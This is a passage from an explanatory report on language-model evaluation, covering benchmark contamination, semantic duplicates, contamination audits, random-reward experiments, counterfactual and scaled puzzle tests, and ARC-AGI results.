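These experiments used a high proportion of duplicates, so the group ran another at what it estimated to be a natural rate. About 40% of MBPP's matches in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates, and 40% of 0.1% is 4 in 10,000. Olmo 3's main fine-tuning set has about two million examples, so at this rate it would include 800 duplicates of each MBPP problem. That is plausible for a problem such as finding the volume of a sphere. But the experimenters applied the rate to MuSR, and it is not the natural rate there because the search found no duplicates of MuSR problems.

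The training set of 10,000 examples included four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries, so the 500 duplicates made up 5% of the set. A clean version had other examples in their place. After ten passes through the data, the scores on the unseen mysteries were as follows.

| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
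| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

Part of Olmo 3's difference comes from the clean model getting worse. It scored 57.4% after five passes, when the two versions were about equal, then fell to 51.0%. Measured against 57.4%, the duplicates added only 5 points. The clean versions of Alibaba's two Qwen models improved with training, so their differences don't have this problem. All three models are small, and larger ones might need less help from duplicates or might gain more from them.

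### Practice on the test task

These gains may instead have come from learning how to work through this kind of story, and not from seeing duplicates of particular test items. Before the extra training, the three models scored between 50% and 55% on the unseen mysteries, where guessing between the two suspects would score 50%. The contaminated training set included 500 murder mysteries with worked solutions, while the clean set had none. The equal gains on the seen and unseen halves in the first experiment fit this explanation well.

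Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the real training items closest to MuSR, and its score hardly changed. But they had found nothing like a MuSR mystery in the data, so those items were not very close. A better comparison would be to train on 500 new mysteries from the same generator, with outlines unrelated to any test item. If that also raised scores by 10 points, the cause would be practice.

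In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this kind of practice "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, since a developer may reasonably prepare a model for the work people will give it. But such preparation spoils comparisons between models even when it involves no test items.

One proposed remedy is to train every model further on the same examples of the task before testing them and comparing their scores. In one study, this removed much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones trained with similar computing power.

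The correction also affected claims about emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly above a certain size. Suppose a small model knows many of the answers to a four-option test but can't handle the format. It will score about 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing, and a larger model that has picked up the format will seem to have acquired the knowledge all at once. After equal practice, smaller models also scored above chance. Larger models still did better, but the sudden jumps largely went away.

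Equal practice can serve as a correction only if the evaluator has permission to train the models, which rules out many closed ones. It also does not remove memorised answers, so a model that memorised the test will keep its advantage.

### Tests for closed models

If the training data are secret, an evaluator can write a new test to match an old one and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Their new test, GSM1k, had more than a thousand problems of the same style and difficulty. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about as well on both. The method requires only the model's inputs and outputs, but any difference in difficulty between the two tests will look like contamination or hide it.

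Dates can also help detect contamination when a benchmark keeps growing. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, recount that OpenAI had reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems. A user then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems he tried and none of the more recent ones. Even if the later problems were a little harder, that could hardly explain a fall from 100% to zero.

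A more direct check is whether a model can reproduce the test. OpenAI used this check in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human-written fix and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to get details of the task from another model without revealing too much itself. The targets were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Other models judged how much each target had revealed and whether GPT-5 had leaked the answer, and people reviewed the strongest cases.

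All three targets had seen some of the tasks. Gemini received only a task's identifier and produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 received part of a one-line summary saying that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact fix, which also covers a missing password, a case missing from the summary.

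Flawed tasks made the contamination worse, because near the top of the scale models had begun to gain points for having seen the answers. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark), such as hidden tests that required a function name the description never gave. A model that had not seen the answers and failed all of these tasks could score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While solving one, it recalled in its written reasoning that a parameter needed by the hidden tests was added in a particular release of the software.

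OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks, including the 4.1% of the benchmark whose tests were too lenient. If the other flagged tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 77%. Since the best score was higher, models must have passed some of them, either by guessing or remembering the unstated requirements or because the reviewers were too strict.

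If a model reproduces test text that nobody could have worked out from the prompt, that is strong evidence that it was exposed to the text. Failure to reproduce the text is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed, since it may have learned from an item without being able to recite it, or its developer may have trained it not to recite. Some benchmark authors also put a unique marker called a canary string in their files. A model that can produce the marker has probably been trained on the file, but one that can't may still have seen the questions elsewhere on the web, in copies that often lack the marker.

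Reproduction tests also need a realistic estimate of what a model could guess. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, removed a word from each of 513 questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and separately removed one of the wrong options. They flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised on average, because models restored the missing text much more often than random guessing would. But for the missing word, their baseline was the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary, about 0.002%. Most people could fill the gap in "the capital of France is the ___ of Paris" without having seen the sentence, so the 72.5% can't be read as a contamination rate. Running the same test on newly written questions would have shown how much of it was ordinary guessing.

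### A black-box audit and its error rates

Models can't recite whole passages from most of their training text, but that text still has subtler effects on their predictions. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect these effects using single tokens. The model predicts the next token at a chosen point in a document twice, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts tend to help if the document is new to the model, but if the model has memorised it, they tend to interfere and may turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

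Each position scores +1 if the extracts turn a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. Predictions change at only about a tenth of positions, so checking positions at random wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document from wording that the document shares with the extracts. With 100 documents and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries.

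They tested the method on 11 open models whose training data are known. Given one dataset that a model had trained on and one that it had not, the score put them in the right order about 95% of the time. At a threshold where 5% of unseen datasets raise a false alarm, the audit detected 89.3% of the seen ones. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common contamination is. An alarm would be right about 95% of the time if half of all benchmarks were in the training data, but only about two-thirds of the time if a tenth were.

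The method did not work on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the document, so their results were unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, text that they had almost certainly seen scored close to text from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that the extracts have few errors to correct. The error rates above therefore apply to small, mostly older models and don't show how reliable an audit of a current commercial model would be. Even on the open models, the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, so some of the difference in scores may reflect date or style.

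### What developers disclose

Developers could save outsiders most of this work. Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers as of September 2024, all with published results on public benchmarks. Only nine came with enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four of these had open training data, and five had a published analysis or description of filtering. The standard was lenient, because the survey did not grade the quality of the methods. Zhang and colleagues want developers to report overlap whenever they report a score on a public test, much as statisticians report confidence intervals.

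There is less recent evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues list the filtering methods in nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3. Every method described in any detail matches text, most often with n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. The report on Gemini 2.5 mentions semantic filtering but does not explain it. Newer reports tend either to omit the subject or to refer readers to an older report. Nine reports are too few to show whether disclosure has become more common since 2024, but they do show that developers still describe their filters more often than they publish what got past them. The search of Olmo 3's data suggests that filters could miss a great deal of test material.

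### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics

In 2025, a data check overturned the obvious interpretation of a surprising result in mathematics training. Developers often improve a model's mathematics by having it write several answers to each problem, checking the final answers by computer and making the correct attempts more likely. Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when attempts were rewarded at random. Rewarding wrong answers also helped, but Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing. Shao's group suggested that the training brought out ways of reasoning that Qwen already had, such as working through a problem in code.

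Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of each problem's text and asked it to continue.

| Result from 60% of the problem's text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of a MATH-500 problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500 problem answered correctly | 53.6% | 2.4% |
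| Rest of a newer problem reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Newer problem answered correctly | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The newer problems came from a May 2025 release of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5. They provide a comparison that the MMLU study lacked, which is needed because models can complete some newer problems exactly too. When given 80% of the text, Qwen did so for 5 of 30 problems from a 2025 exam and Llama for 3, presumably because the last few words of a maths problem are often predictable. Qwen completed far more, 17 of 30, from the 2024 exam.

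Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on arithmetic expressions that a program had generated at random, so no earlier text could contain the answers. With accurate rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. When the rewards favoured bad answers, performance collapsed. The researchers concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen recall memorised solutions.

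The test for memorised problems is convincing, but the arithmetic experiment is less decisive. Besides being new, the long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. The experimenters also had to change the reward to give partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never got every decimal place right. Random rewards might therefore fail on the calculations for reasons unrelated to memory. New competition problems would have been a closer match.

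The evaluation harness also distorted the results. Qwen2.5-Math scored much lower on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues used the standard chat format than when they gave it the bare problem. Much of its apparent gain from training only recovered the score it could already reach without the format. Anyone who had tested both formats before training would have had a much smaller effect to explain.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that contamination causes the gains from random rewards. They argue that a strong model gains because most of its attempts are already right, so random rewards do less damage. They trained a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's outputs, and random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% before the training run broke down. A smaller Qwen model, probably contaminated as well, did not gain in the same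 way. This suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains. They may still depend on it, though, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and the stronger model show signs of having seen MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues have a stronger case against one proposed mechanism. The training method limits how far a token's probability can rise in one step, for instance to 20% above its old value. A token at 50% can therefore rise only to 60%, but a token at 85% has a ceiling of 102%, so the limit doesn't restrict it. Wu and colleagues, following Shao's group, argued that this lets random rewards keep strengthening tokens that were already likely, including memorised answers. Chen and colleagues removed the limit and often still saw improvement, while runs with the limit sometimes got worse. The limit had affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

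*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) again offers memorisation as the explanation and traces it to particular layers of the model. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model could start getting a question right for other reasons, so this definition assumes part of what the analysis is meant to explain.

It is therefore still unclear how random rewards work, but the original results no longer support a claim about reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math could recite the endings of more than half the problems in MATH-500, so its score on that test can't show that it became better at unfamiliar problems. Settling the remaining questions would require training a strong model with random rewards and scoring it, in the format where it performs best, on competition problems written after the model's release.

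## Writing tests that differ from the training data in known ways

Evaluators can search the training data to find which test items a model may have seen. They can also write items that differ from the training data in a chosen way. If nothing else has changed, they can tell whether the model's success depended on that difference by checking whether it does worse on the new items.

Psychologists use this method on animals and babies, whose minds they can't inspect. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hooves. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer,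 or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping. Pfungst learned this from behaviour alone, by thinking of another way Hans could get the right answers and then removing what Hans would need to do it.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to vary the problem "Maya buys 3 notebooks at £4 each and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get?" The evaluator first names the difference to test, because each kind of change tends to introduce another.

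| Difference under test | Changed problem | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Names and values | Tomasz buys 7 notebooks at £13 each and pays with a £100 note | The multiplication is harder |
| Rules | The same problem, with every number in base nine | The instructions are longer and easier to misread |
| Length | Maya visits 12 shops and buys something different in each | The answer takes more writing, with more chances to slip |
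| Task | An unfamiliar game with no instructions | The model has to answer in a format it has never used |

The next step is to hold everything in the last column fixed as far as possible, for instance by choosing new prices that are as easy to multiply as the old ones. The same model also has to take the original problems, with the same harness and number of attempts, because a score of 70% on the changed problems means little without the score on the originals.

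People or a program should then solve the changed version, to catch impossible problems and measure how much harder the change made the rest. If the model's score drops by 10 points and people's scores do too, the model's drop is not evidence of memorisation. Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with several kinds of change.

A problem that differs from the original test can still resemble the training data. If the training data is public, the evaluator can search it for the changed problems. Otherwise, the evaluator needs another reason to think they are new, such as having written them after training ended and kept them secret. Generating problems at random also works if there are very many possible problems, but once the evaluator publishes the generator, a developer can use it to make training data.

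### New names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, into templates, and a program filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

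Some small open models scored 12 to 15 points higher on their best set of 100 problems than on their worst, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The average drop from the original problems to the new versions is better evidence of fragility, and it was tiny for the strongest models. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both. The strongest models had also held up on the newly written problems in GSM1k.

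Scores fell far more when the experimenters added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. GPT-4o lost about 32 points, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview lost 17.5, and the weakest model lost 65. School problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, so pupils might also have subtracted the small kiwis. The experiment had no human group for comparison.

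These results are out of date. A test on which GPT-4o scored 95% can barely separate the models of 2026, and a 2024 model's mistake on a problem about small kiwis is not evidence about models that now prove open conjectures. Developers can also generate millions of renamed problems to train on, so changing the names and numbers in a well-known template no longer makes an item different from the training data.

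### New rules

A counterfactual task keeps the procedure and changes a rule that normally holds. In base nine, for example, you carry at nine instead of ten, so 47 + 35 is 83, not 82. Someone who understands carrying can adapt, but relying on memorised sums gives 82.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu, Linlu Qiu and colleagues built 11 tasks, each with a familiar and a counterfactual version. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base ten and much worse in base nine. It did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers often use, than in nine and eleven. To check whether the model had understood the changed rule, the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes after 8 in base nine. GPT-4 mostly got these right, so a misunderstanding of "base nine" could not explain most of the wrong sums. But it also got more sums right than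 it could have by recalling base-ten answers.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis made a similar change to letter puzzles, in which, for example, if abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt. They gave people and several GPT models versions of these puzzles with a reordered alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. This result is stronger than the kiwi result because the human group shows that the new alphabets didn't make the puzzles much harder for everyone.

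Models were still falling back on familiar rules in the spring of 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, and its makers examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models repeatedly mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and other classics. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves as a result. Both models scored below 1%. Newer models have since overcome the problem on these games.

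### Longer problems

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on four puzzles that an experimenter can make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ discs takes $2^N - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every move for a program to check.

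Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which was about ten discs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both kinds failed every time. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that size, although they had room to write more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not acquired problem-solving methods that generalise.

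Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the largest Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limits, and that some models had written that they were stopping to save space. In another puzzle, actors and their talent agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the scoring program had counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 Hanoi discs, and they wrote correct ones.

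The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right, but the one about output limits is only partly right. If each move takes about ten tokens, 13 discs require some 82,000 tokens, which is more than the limit of 64,000, so the model was certain to fail regardless of its ability. Ten discs require only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit would not explain a failure at that size. Lawsen's program test is weak evidence of generalisation because many programming textbooks include a Tower of Hanoi program.

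A small error rate could explain much of the sudden failure. Suppose a model follows the right procedure but gets each move wrong one time in a thousand. Its chance of solving $N$ discs without a mistake is $0.999^{2^N-1}$, which is 88% for 7 discs, 36% for 10 and under 2% for 12. Its scores would appear to collapse as discs were added, even though its method stayed the same.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models easily handled river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could solve it a few moves at a time, which removes most of the output problem. So the original experiment had found a real weakness on the Tower of Hanoi, but its river-crossing result came from an error in the test.

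### Demands that have nothing to do with the claim

Every test item requires more than the ability being tested. The model also has to read the notation, keep track of earlier steps, use the right format and fit its answer into the space allowed. If a model can work out 90% of a set of puzzles but runs out of space on a random half of them, it will score about 45%. An evaluator who makes the puzzles longer increases several of these demands at once and can't tell from the score which one the model failed to meet.

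An evaluator can test the extra demand separately, for example by giving a model the 1,023 correct moves for ten discs and asking it to copy them out. A model that can't do this has a problem with long output, whether or not it can work out the moves. The evaluator can also remove the demand, for example by asking only for the 500th move.

Extra demands also distort comparisons between larger and smaller models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, gave models the same kinds of problem in more and less demanding forms. Models scored lower on the more demanding forms, and small models' scores fell the most. An evaluator who used only a demanding form would overestimate how much more the larger models knew.

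### Chollet's case for behavioural tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet made the best-known case for studying generalisation from behaviour alone. He argues that skill at a task can come from an ability to learn, from built-in knowledge or from practice, and that a developer with enough data can produce almost any level of skill. A high score on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence of an ability to learn. If every test-taker starts with the same relevant knowledge and gets the same small amount of practice, the remaining differences in score should reflect how efficiently each one learns.

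Chollet put this into practice with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles require only what children typically know before they are four, such as that objects persist, along with simple counting and geometry. The puzzles used for official scores are not public.

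If this works, the evaluator doesn't need access to the training data or the model's internals. A model that solves a puzzle with a truly new rule must have worked out something about the rule from the examples, because it had no stored answer to retrieve.

But a model can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. Mitchell's group gave o3, two other reasoning models and people a simpler set of puzzles called ConceptARC and asked them to solve each puzzle and state its rule. When the models' grids were right, their stated rules were as intended about 70% of the time. The rest were wrong or fitted the examples in an unintended way. People stated the intended rule about 90% of the time. A model's description may not match what it actually did, so this experiment can't show which rule it used. Still, an evaluator who wants to claim more than that a model gives correct answers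 should ask it for more than answers, or write test grids on which the intended rule and the likely alternatives give different results.

The larger difficulty is controlling how much a model has practised on similar puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 after OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests. The rules allowed this, since the organisers publish those puzzles to teach the format. Later evidence of practice, from Gemini 3 Deep Think, was less expected. Models receive the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, and ARC has its own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code, yet the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that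 ARC data must be well represented in the model.

The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones were no longer very new to them. A developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat the cycle for millions of puzzles. The colour code is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but it doesn't show that the data included the private puzzles or how many points the exposure was worth. It still undermines the assumption that all models start with the same practice.

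### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. To make sure players couldn't succeed by luck, the developers had a program press buttons at random up to a million times and checked that it never completed any level after the introductory one.

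The developers also tested whether each game was new. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This standard is lenient and mainly detects near-copies. If each separate solution takes 200 lines, the games count as too similar only if the combined program fits into 200 lines. Two games whose solutions share 150 lines could pass, because the combined program would still take 250. The developers also tried to avoid similarities with existing video games.

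Models lose points for taking more actions than people. The score for a completed level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right),$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ the number the model used. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count.

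When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. People had solved all 135 games, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. Later levels carry more weight, but a model that finished only the first of six levels in every game, at the baseline's pace, would still score about 5%. Scores below 1% therefore mean that models in March made almost no efficient progress even on the opening levels.

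| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The low scores came partly from a demand unrelated to working out games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Developers could have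 trained on the public games, but prior exposure is unlikely to explain the difference because both runs used the same model and games. OpenAI did have an interest in this result.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both a standard harness and an adapted one. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The adapted harness uses the memory features that the developer built for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each reasoning setting. With the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapted one, they were all between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning turned off, so memory was evidently the main obstacle.

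The 100% figure is more relevant to the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can work out unfamiliar games of this kind, because the adapted harness contains no information about the games and only stops discarding what the model has learned. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness built for particular games and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

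The 70.3% score instead measures how well the model does when it has to manage its own notes through an interface it wasn't designed for. It is also the fairer basis for comparing models, and the choice of harness can change which model scores highest. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra's results also rule out trial and error in the game as an explanation. The model was run with the adapted harness at its highest reasoning setting. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Its notes contained a shorthand it had made up for each game's objects and rules. Before launch, the foundation had expected even successful models to need far more exploration than people.

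It is harder to judge whether the games were still new to these models in every important respect. The private games may have been unseen, but the format and 25 examples had been public for months, so developers could have trained on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Nobody has reported the same check for GPT-6.2 Astra.

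So Chollet's argument holds only for the kind of novelty the evaluator has ensured. The 100% result is good evidence that a model can learn new games in a known format from very little play, but weaker evidence about how it would do on new kinds of task. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

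### Why one kind of change is not enough

An evaluator who finds that a model handles one kind of change may be tempted to report that it generalises. The study of language inference by Boglioni and colleagues, published in December 2025, is a direct test of that step. Its main finding was that unexpectedly good results on one outside test had no stable correlation with unexpectedly good results on another. Raw scores would have hidden this, because scores on all the tests tend to rise together as a model gets better at its training task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each outside score from the score on the training task and kept only the difference:

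$$e^d_t = s^d_t - f^d(s^{\text{in}}_t).$$

Here $s^d_t$ is the score on outside test $d$ at point $t$ in training, $s^{\text{in}}_t$ is the score on the training task at the same point, and $f^d$ is the prediction. The correlations are between these differences for each pair of outside tests.

Agreement between tests was no higher for larger models than for smaller ones. The scores also suggest how misleading a single test could be. The table gives average scores for the largest model of each family after training on the SNLI dataset. Guessing would score 50%.

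| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

An evaluator would conclude that OPT generalises better if they used only SciTail, but worse if they used only PAWS. The correlations support a narrower conclusion than the table because they compare points within one model's training. They don't rule out that models which do well on one outside test also tend to do well on others.

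Current models show a similar split on the three ARC tests. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but combines several rules, so people take about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 changes the task altogether. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the models' scores.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
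| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The leading models score only a few points lower when complexity increases, but Muse Spark Open scores more than 30 points lower. Inkling 2 Small trails GPT-6.2 by 2 points on the first test and 97 on the third. The table doesn't list the harness each model used, so differences in harness may explain some of the 97-point gap, and training on similar puzzles may explain some of the high scores on the first two tests. Even so, nobody could have predicted the scores on the third test from those on the first.

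Doing well on abstract puzzles may not carry over to ordinary work either. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' results on ARC with their popularity among users and their scores on practical tasks, and found that the model ahead on one was often not ahead on another. They propose dropping the idea of a single underlying intelligence and measuring how well and how reliably a model performs across a broad range of tasks. This avoids inferring general ability from puzzle results, but evaluators still have to choose which tasks to include.

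A test that changes problems in one way supports claims only about that kind of change. If a model solves problems with new names as well as it solves the originals, the evaluator can report that new names don't affect it, but not that it will handle longer problems. An evaluator who tests several changes should choose ones that make different demands on the model, because testing five ways of changing the names adds little to testing one. The evaluator should also report the change on which the model did worst, since an average would hide it. The school's pupils will bring longer problems as the year goes on, so a test with longer problems is more useful to the school than any number of tests with new names.

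## Controlling the training data to find what produces a skill

A model that trained on a semantic duplicate of a test item may have learned enough from other material to solve the item anyway. The duplicate caused the success only if the same training without it would have produced a model that failed the item, or failed it more often.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, made the comparison for facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the text. They counted a fact as correct only if the model chose the right name in three different wordings, and the model got 20.5% right. They then deleted every sentence that contained both names from a fact the model had got right, along with many that contained only one, and trained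 a second model on the rest. The second model scored only 3.2 percentage points lower.

That small drop is the net result of larger gains and losses. The second model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first had known. It gained about 160 others, partly because deleting a name such as Warsaw also removes a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals. The second model still knew about 60% of the first model's facts without the sentences that most obviously taught them. Some clues probably escaped the filter, such as a city in one sentence and its country in the next. Even so, an evaluator who had only found the matching sentences would have attributed all 660 facts to them.

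Nobody can retrain a large model once for each document removed, so researchers build small training sets of their own, teach an existing model a few known examples, or estimate how removing a document would have changed the model.

### Training from scratch on invented data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues trained models only on strings of letters and two operations. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the string after each.

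The model was right every time on combinations of operations that it had practised. The experimenters then trained a model on three of the four possible combinations and tested it on the fourth. Its intermediate steps were correct, but only 0.01% of its final answers were, although it had seen each operation in both first and second place. In another test, a model that had practised the operations in one order had to apply them in the other. Its steps were wrong, but its answer was right every time because the two orders happen to produce the same string.

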